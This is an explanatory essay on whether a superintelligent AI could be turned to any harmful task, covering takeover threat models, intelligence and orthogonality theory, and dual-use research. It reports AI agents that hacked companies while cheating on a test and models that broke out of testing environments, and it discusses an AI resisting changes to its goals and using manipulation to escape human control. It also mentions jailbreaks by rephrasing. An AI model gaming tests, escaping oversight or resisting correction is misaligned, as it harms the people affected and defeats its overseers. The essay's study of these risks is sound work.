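# Could a superintelligent system be turned to any harmful task?

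## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence could be pointed at any task?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many warnings about it rest on the inference that a system that thinks better than people about almost everything could take on almost any task, including terrible ones such as making a pathogen or starting a war. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reason that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve "any kind of goal", that some goals might require destroying humanity, and that such an AI can therefore easily bring about a catastrophe, by somebody's design or by accident. They treat this reasoning as common ground and go on to argue about whether safety measures help, which suggests how familiar the inference has become. Critics answer that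 however well a system thinks, it can do little directly without a body, tools or a laboratory.

### The dispute of September 2026

Much of the public encountered the argument in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that the technology would soon yield superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

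Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, rather than fake, given the pressure of a race in which each company expects that if it stops, a rival will move faster. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

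Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists earlier resignations with similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024, and admits to not knowing why this one spread. The timing may be why. AI had just solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and a swarm of AI agents had recently hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown.

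Coxon's posts did not explain how AI would kill anyone. He later conceded that he needed to work on this, and that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press gathered the best-known ones in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026): AI designs a disease that nobody can stop, sets off a nuclear war, or turns the Earth into paper clip factories. They also quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He called the arguments "sci-fi" and thought they helped the companies recruit.

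Other critics went further. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of destruction on everyone else. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. It is reasonable to suspect the motives of companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were. That suspicion fits Coxon less well, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether. People's motives for making the claim also don't settle whether it is true.

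### The basic terms

Writers use "superintelligence" loosely. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes it as AI more capable than humans, and adds that great skill at particular problems is different from surpassing people in every domain. A calculator is better than any accountant at long division, but it can't give legal advice about a divorce. A superintelligence would surpass human experts at both. The AI that solved the mathematics problem was much closer to superintelligence than a calculator is, but success in one field does not meet the definition.

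A general-purpose system, such as a smartphone, is one that people can give many different kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for AI that can perform "a variety of tasks", which is much less than any task. The report even counts models that predict molecular structures as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt them to several related jobs. Generality is also separate from superior ability. The report describes leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel on difficult tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

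Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmithing course teaches skills for helping people who are locked out, but a burglar could use them too. In AI, the standard example is software, since a system that writes working code can also help write malware. In a biological case from the Associated Press report, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to study mutations that make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research could lead to better vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

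Misuse is harm that a person directs a system to cause. The burglar with the locksmithing certificate is an everyday example, as is someone who has a chatbot write letters to cheat pensioners. Misalignment is when a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a lorry driver sets a satnav to the fastest route, and it directs the lorry down a narrow lane past a school. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer wanted that, but the setting was based on travel time and didn't account for the children. The paper clip story is the same mistake on a planetary scale, and the agents that hacked companies to pass a test are a small real case.

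Most public discussion divides the possible disasters this way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The safety report likewise separates malicious use from malfunctions. It classes "loss of control" as a malfunction, and uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

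### Four questions inside one claim

Advocates of the claim sometimes say that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would do harm, any more than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh finds this annoying, and it leaves a sceptic with nothing to check. The claim is easier to examine when separated into four questions, about capability, redirectability, access and intent. These are easiest to see in a harmless example, such as a town asking a superintelligent system to build a road bridge over its river.

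Capability is what the system could do if it tried and had the means. For the bridge, this means being able to work out the loads, read the soil surveys, and choose a span that will survive a flood. The town can test much of this before construction by having its own engineers check the drawings.

Redirectability is how easily whoever directs the system can set it to a new aim. A system that spent yesterday on the town's tax records and can start on the bridge after one typed sentence is highly redirectable, while a chess program is not, however well it plays. Redirectability also depends on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and limits on who may use it. Safeguards wouldn't stop the system from working on a bridge, but it might refuse to plan a bridge's demolition. A refusal may not stop every user. According to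 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify.

A system's access is the set of actions it can take, given its permissions, tools, money, equipment and human helpers. A finished bridge design is a computer file. Building the bridge also takes planning permission, steel, cranes and a crew, and the system has these only if somebody supplies them or it finds a way to get them.

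Intent is whether any person or the system itself is aiming for the result. In the bridge example, the town wants the bridge. But suppose the council had asked only for quicker journeys to the hospital, and had given the system a budget and the authority to place orders. The system might then commission a bridge through somebody's orchard that no resident had requested, and the bridge would be the system's own aim. For harmful outcomes, intent has to be read broadly enough to cover three cases: a user may want the harm, the system may aim for it, or the system may pursue another goal that causes the harm, as in the paper clip example.

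If the aim changes from building a bridge to carrying out an attack, some of the four answers change more than others. Both may require much the same kind of capability, namely planning and technical knowledge. Access changes a great deal, because a bridge builder can buy steel from a mill and get approval from a planning office, while an attacker faces suppliers who refuse to sell, as well as guards, police and laws.

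Coxon's sentence about superhuman systems covers two of the four, capability and access. Hacking anything and revolutionising any field are capabilities. Acquiring power and resources is a matter of access, but Coxon presents it as another thing a clever enough system will be able to do. Walsh rejects this step. He argues that the paper clip scenario "confuses intelligence with power", because the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Whether capability brings access is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate.

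Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, divide the argument for extinction into only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Powerful" seems to cover both capability and access, so showing that a system will be extremely intelligent is not enough to establish the first premise.

A little arithmetic shows why the division matters. Write C, R, A and I for the four conditions: the system has the capability, someone or something can set it to the aim, it has the access, and somebody (or the system) has the intent. If a disaster needs all four, its probability is

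P(C) × P(R, given C) × P(A, given C and R) × P(I, given C, R and A).

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.009, or just under 1%, even though the person who chose them is nearly sure about the capability. Suppose Coxon is right that a capable system can get its own access, and the third value rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The product is then about 4%. Intent can change the result even more. A system with one careful owner may never encounter anyone who wants serious harm, but by early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, and the chance that at least one of them wants it is close to 1. Raising the fourth value from 0.1 to about 1 as well brings the product to about 40%. These figures show how two people can agree about how capable the machines will be and still disagree widely about the risk, though they are not estimates of it.

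### Three meanings of "dangerous"

The conclusion of the inference is also ambiguous, because "dangerous" can mean three things. A parked lorry is dangerous in that it can kill someone. A lorry with a drunk driver at the wheel is dangerous in that it is likely to kill someone. A lorry too heavy for any barrier on the road to stop is dangerous in that it can do harm that others cannot prevent. People in the AI debate use the word in all three senses, often without saying which they mean.

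The claim that a superintelligence could be pointed at any task is about its ability. When Cappelen and colleagues write that an AI "could" use its capacities for any goal, they leave open how often that would happen. Developers also consider what is possible when they take precautions. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer can take this precaution without believing that an attack is probable.

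Forecasts of extinction are claims about likelihood. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, takes the firmest position. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) states that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Hubinger's 10% is also a forecast of this kind, as are the other personal estimates that insiders call p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios collected several, ranging from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. A 2024 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Smith cites, found a median of 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

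These numbers deserve little weight as measurements. Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, calls such figures wild guesses. People also define doom differently, some counting only extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Guerrero-Saade's "sci-fi" most naturally means "unlikely". Franzen (2026) also disputes likelihood in one argument in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen worries more about misuse, with people sending AI on destructive missions against other people. The Associated Press reporters say many AI researchers share this worry, and humans were in charge even in the biological attack that RAND analysts outlined in a study of extinction scenarios. Lennard is also talking about likelihood, in a sense, because the harms she wants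 people to look at are already happening.

The safety report defines "loss of control" as having no clear way to regain control, which makes it an unpreventable kind of danger. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it, but its evidence stops before December 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those episodes fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they weaken any assumption that a system can access only what it has permission to access.

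Walsh's point about courts and protesters responds to this third meaning, as does Franzen's other argument, that people could fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AIs of their own. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that an even match would be enough, because protection has to be precise every time while destruction needs no such accuracy, and even a brief lapse in the balance could be disastrous. Their argument is general and may hold better in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, where both sides already use AI, the safety report does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

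## Does the ability to do anything follow from being superintelligent?

The inference from superintelligence to any harmful task has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence beats the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.
2. Making a weapon or provoking a war consists of tasks.
3. The hard part of those tasks is cognitive.
4. Someone can set the system to any aim, or it can adopt the aim itself.
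5. So a superintelligence could make the weapon or provoke the war.

Premise 1 is a definition, so nobody can refute it, but it can't show that any machine will ever meet it. If a system turned out to be hopeless at military planning, a defender of the argument could reply that it wasn't a superintelligence, and the argument would then not apply to that system. Definitions also vary in how much they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes about ten times faster. A machine slightly better than the best human in every field would fall well short of this definition.

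Premise 2 is also close to a definition, since people can describe almost any deliberate project as a list of jobs. Starting a war is harder to describe this way than building a weapon, because the last step is another government's decision to fight, which a provocateur can encourage but can't make.

The other two premises are empirical. One is that the hard part of a project is cognitive, which varies by project and can be checked by looking at how such projects have succeeded and failed. The other is that a system will take on any aim, which depends on how its developers built it.

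Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. "Nearly every" allows exceptions, and the tasks that matter might be among them. A system could also beat humans at a task they do badly and still fail at it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of weather, where chaos limits prediction, so an AI probably couldn't forecast much further ahead than people can. The easy parts of a task also have to be done. Inventing the recipe may be the hard part of winning a baking contest, but the winner also needs an oven. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the system has or can get the means to do the parts that aren't cognitive.

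Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that danger depends on a system's autonomy, access, persistence and safeguards as well as its capability. They therefore reject "more capable AI, greater danger" as a summary of the problem. They don't think one formula could combine these factors for every case, because different disasters have different requirements. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

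### A mathematical definition of intelligence

A formal version of the definition makes it easier to check how much it implies. The best known comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through a large number of definitions by psychologists and others and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned that into a formula:

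Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It is a rule that gives the chances of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
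- V(π, μ) is the value the agent achieves, meaning the total reward it can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

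One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are strongly biased, an agent that learns will eventually notice and change its guess. A high Υ requires this sort of learning in an enormous variety of games. Simple games count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

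A toy version with four environments and invented numbers shows what the weights do.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Running a restaurant | 10 | 0.000977 | 0 | 1 |

A perfect agent would score 0.875977, the sum of the weights. Agent A scores 0.875, which is 99.9% of the maximum, although it fails completely at running the restaurant. Agent B scores only about 0.788, or 90% of the maximum, but it runs the restaurant perfectly, so anyone who cares about the restaurant should hire B. A real restaurant would also take far more than ten bits to describe, and even at twenty bits, failing at it would lower the score by only about one part in a million.

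This proves only that the definition allows such a failure. Legg and Hutter point out that a very high score requires good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones, and it would be strange if an agent that could learn all of that couldn't learn to run a restaurant. But an excellent learner can still fail where one mistake is fatal. In another of their examples, a questioner offers a player $10 notes one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A sensible player has learned to say yes by then and is killed, while a less intelligent player who says no for no good reason survives. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ, does not get the highest reward in every environment; as Genewein and colleagues explain, it gets the highest weighted average.

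A low score doesn't make a system harmless either. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low Υ because it could only play chess. By the same reasoning, a narrow system could be excellent at one harmful task and still score close to zero.

The measure has well-known problems. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that it gives very high weight to the simplest problems, and that a very intelligent being might do worse than less intelligent ones on some problems. The weights also depend on the reference computer. A different choice could give the restaurant a much shorter description, and then agent A's failure would lower its score far more. No program can calculate K exactly, so nobody can work out the true score of a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to work around this problem, acknowledges that the original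 is a theoretical definition and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues don't use it literally either, but to give some grounding to the idea of general ability.

The formula also takes an agent's access as given. Legg and Hutter fix the list of actions the agent can send, such as left, right, up and down, before scoring starts, and each environment determines what those actions do. The score depends on how well the agent chooses from the list, so we can't tell from it which actions a real system will have.

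Suppose a program looks after a greenhouse, and its actions open the vents and turn on the taps. Someone copies it into a second greenhouse where the gardener has disconnected the taps. The program's policy π and its intelligence score Υ are unchanged, but in the second greenhouse the tomatoes die in August whatever it does. If the reward is for live tomatoes, the expected reward V is close to zero there for every agent, including AIXI.

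Coxon, who thinks superhuman systems will acquire power and resources, could accept all this. Perhaps the program can persuade the gardener to reconnect the taps by displaying a message on a screen. A better agent is more likely to find a message that works if one exists, but whether one exists depends on the gardener. Walsh, who points to courts and protesters, is in effect saying that many people would resist such persuasion. In Legg and Hutter's terms, Coxon and Walsh disagree about the environment, μ, and facts about the agent, π, won't settle the matter alone.

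### What the orthogonality thesis supports

The idea that a superintelligence could have any aim usually rests on the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom argued for this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A planner with that skill can use it for any end, including counting the grains of sand on an island or making paper clips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

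The thesis could be true even if morality is real. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. A machine could likewise plan superbly yet lack whatever makes people respond to moral reasons. So the thesis counts against Franzen's hope that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Such an AI might value humanity, but its intelligence wouldn't guarantee that.

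*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are not so easy to separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, the paper clip scenario is highly unrealistic. The argument may be right about how minds, at least evolved ones, come to exist. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal.

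That footnote matters a great deal for premise 4, the claim that a given system will take on any aim. The orthogonality thesis is that for almost every aim there could be an intelligent system that has it. It doesn't follow that any one system would take on every aim. A brilliant chemist could be a poisoner, but that is no reason to think that the chemist at the local water company would poison someone on request. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in this modest way, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is a reason for developers not to assume that a system is benevolent, but it isn't evidence that the system will do whatever anyone tells it.

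Bostrom's paper also argues that an agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. But if he is right in general, a highly intelligent system with firm goals of its own would be harder to redirect than a simple one. This creates some tension between the fear of misuse, which is mostly about systems that accept new aims, and the fear of misalignment, which is mostly about systems that stubbornly pursue their own. A terrorist would have little use for a system that resists every new aim. Both fears can be reasonable, since nobody knows which kind of system developers will end up with.

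### The case for redirectability

The best case for premise 4 comes from how companies build and sell AI rather than from philosophy. They sell the same model to law firms, hospitals and teenagers with homework, and it is worth paying for because it will take on whatever task the customer types next. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals doesn't count against this case, because it covers only final goals. He expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals constantly. If a system's final goal is to do what its user asks, a new request, even a terrible one, doesn't change that goal.

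Legg and Hutter built something like this ability into their definition of intelligence. They wanted agents that could take on many goals, but didn't want to assume that an agent understands language. So they gave every agent the single fixed goal of collecting as much reward as possible, and let the environment determine what earns reward. They compare this to training an animal with treats, where the animal always wants the treat but the trainer chooses which trick earns it. An agent that scores high on their measure can therefore be redirected almost by definition, at least by whoever controls the reward.

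The argument also relies on retraining. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) says that an AI system can usually learn to achieve a goal or measure of success if people can cleanly define it. Someone with a model's files and enough computing power can retrain the model until it behaves as they like, without having to persuade it.

This is convincing for ordinary tasks, but it requires a clearly defined task and feedback on performance. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but a system can't practice starting real wars in the same way, so training for that aim would have to rely on simulations or on skills the system had learned elsewhere. Whether a system can be redirected also depends on who is trying to do it. A developer can retrain a model, and so can a thief who has copied it, but an ordinary user can only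 ask, and the model may refuse. How well refusals hold up, and whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of training, are empirical questions.

Refusing harmful tasks needn't make a system much less intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, either. An agent that did extremely well everywhere except in environments that reward harm would lose only the weight of those environments from its score, just as agent A lost only the weight of the restaurant.

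### From intelligence to power

A system that accepts a harmful aim still needs the means to pursue it. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence has a chapter on how an AI might get them, with a list of six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to one that wanted control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives them as follows:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
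- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

Of Bostrom's six superpowers, intelligence amplification and strategizing add capability. The other four turn capability into access, but each needs a little access to begin with. A hacker needs a network connection, a manipulator needs someone to talk to, a business needs customers, and a research programme usually needs somewhere to build and test things. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so being better than the best human hacker wouldn't be enough. A system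 might start with only one or two of the six and use them to get others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could build itself better social skills.

A list of useful powers doesn't show that a superintelligence would have them. The usual argument that it would is a comparison with animals. The abstract of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* says that humans owe their dominant position to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016, uses the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people but still live in our zoos. It also addresses the objection that lions would tear apart a single human dropped among them with no materials for making tools. According to the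 FAQ, a superintelligence would be better off than that human because it would arrive in a civilisation full of people and technology that it could manipulate.

The writer David Chapman replies that humans became powerful too late for the comparison to work. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years they were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. Human power grew dramatically again with the industrial revolution, almost certainly not because people had become cleverer. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, similarly argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer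 and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks why the relevant comparison shouldn't be an elephant and a mouse.

Chapman probably overstates how weak early humans were. One participant in the reading group pointed out that Stone Age people had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Another answered that stone tools, clothing and fire were enough for that, and attributed the enormous gains of the past 20,000 years to culture. Both can be right, since accumulating knowledge may require a certain level of intelligence even if most of the power comes from the knowledge.

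AI Impacts illustrates this with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and built, and from banks, messaging and other ways of working together. AI Impacts applies the same point to weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society's research. This is a good objection when a system is only somewhat superhuman, but it is much weaker when the system meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues and can outdo tens of thousands of experts. Such a system would be closer to the whole project than to von Neumann, at least for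 the thinking part of the work.

Even if culture made humans powerful, as Chapman argues, a system that was better at culture might become powerful the same way. AI can already take in much of what people have written down, and AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting knowledge from it and at coordinating with one another. Genewein and colleagues add that people can copy an AI with its memories intact and that the copies can share what they learn, so a superintelligence's cultural evolution could eventually run much faster than ours. They also say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

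Some of what Bob inherits isn't in any text. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from the knowledge that went into building the factory, even if the owner has never seen it written down. Bob can also sign contracts, hold a job and vote. AI Impacts argues that if power comes mostly from dealing with society, an AI's power will depend on the role people give it, and they may choose to give it a small one. For instance, they may not pay it wages, so the money from its work would go to its owners. That limits a system acting for itself more than it limits misuse, because a system working for a government or a rich company can use its owner's money, staff and legal rights.

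## Do dangerous abilities come along with useful ones?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that nobody can keep an AI's skill at medicine separate from skill at poisoning people for long, because "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". People want AI to discover truths about nature because those truths are enormously valuable. But dangerous truths are closely related to the valuable ones, and Nielsen expects a system that is good at finding truths to find both.

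Nielsen's main example is quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the early twentieth century. It led to semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen can't see how humanity could have had the benefits without the weapons, and points out that few people would give up modern medicine and computers to be rid of them.

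Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, explains the mechanism using gene therapy, in which modified viruses carry genes into a patient's cells. Designers of these therapies have to learn to control how a virus behaves in the body. Someone who knows how to make such a treatment safer can very often use the same knowledge to make it more dangerous. Similarly, a cardiologist who knows what dose of a drug steadies a heartbeat has a fair idea of what dose would stop it.

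In a footnote, Nielsen calls the dial a heuristic and admits that it doesn't really fit nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. The broader argument is that understanding gives people control over matter, and there is no reason to assume in advance that this control will favour good ends or bad ones. Nielsen treats whether deeper understanding does more good than harm as an empirical question about our universe.

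The argument that useful abilities bring dangerous ones is strongest within a single field. A system that understands viruses well enough to design treatments probably also knows a lot that would help someone do harm with them. But a system that is excellent at geology may know nothing about viruses. This hardly matters for a superintelligence, which would know both subjects, but it matters for developers, who may be able to choose which fields a system learns.

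Nielsen's conclusion is also about ability, and a capable system can still refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen accepts that companies have had some success in training their models to refuse, but thinks the arrangement is unstable because people have to agree on what counts as a safe answer, whereas nature determines what counts as understanding it. Armies, open-source groups and people who value truth for its own sake will all disagree about which answers are safe.

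### A drug-discovery program in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for new drugs using software that normally penalises toxicity when it designs a molecule. When the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how AI might be misused, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had the software reward toxicity instead. Nobody made any of the resulting molecules, but according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 within hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

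Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Urbina as saying that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team was uneasy about the results and stopped without narrowing down the list or testing anything, so the toxicity of the new molecules is only the software's prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, doubted that people could learn much about real weapons from the exercise. She said past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

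The study is a clear case of dual use, whatever its practical importance. The software could avoid toxic molecules only because it could recognise them, and without that ability it would have been worse at designing medicines. It could do little except design molecules.

### Does dangerous knowledge rise with general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same connection across dozens of language models, to learn which safety tests measure something other than general ability. One test they examined was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

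To get a single measure of general ability, they collected the models' scores on 12 ordinary tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that list of weights, the general ability of model i is

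score(i) = (B × PC₁)(i).

Finally they ranked the models by this score and by their WMDP results, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the rankings agree except that the second and third models swap places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

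Across 26 chat models, hazardous knowledge correlated strongly with general ability. It also correlated with the computing power used in training, for the models with an available estimate.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Computer security | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Ren and colleagues give these figures minus signs because they count ignorance of the answers as safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams. So a model's general ability predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as a student's score on one of those sections predicts their score on the other.

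These models are old now, and a correlation doesn't show that one thing causes the other. Taller children tend to know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. General ability and hazardous knowledge could likewise rise together because bigger training runs include more of everything people have written, including the dangerous parts. Models can also do better on the test without knowing more of the material. A later team found that a model that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, while guessing would get 25%. Some of the rise in scores with general ability may therefore have come from exam technique.

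Ren and colleagues also tested how well the models resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules. More capable models did somewhat worse on three such tests, with correlations between capability and resistance of −28% to −43%. These 2024 results suggest that greater intelligence doesn't automatically make models better at refusing, though it does seem to make them more knowledgeable. Developers have since added other safeguards.

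More recent evidence concerns what models can do as well as what they know. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. The model was good enough at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the developers trained a model for useful abilities and got a dangerous one as well.

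### Mathematics and code-breaking

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent a message. Most of it depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, so a system that gets better at mathematics might also get better at breaking codes.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July 2026 to find two improved attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

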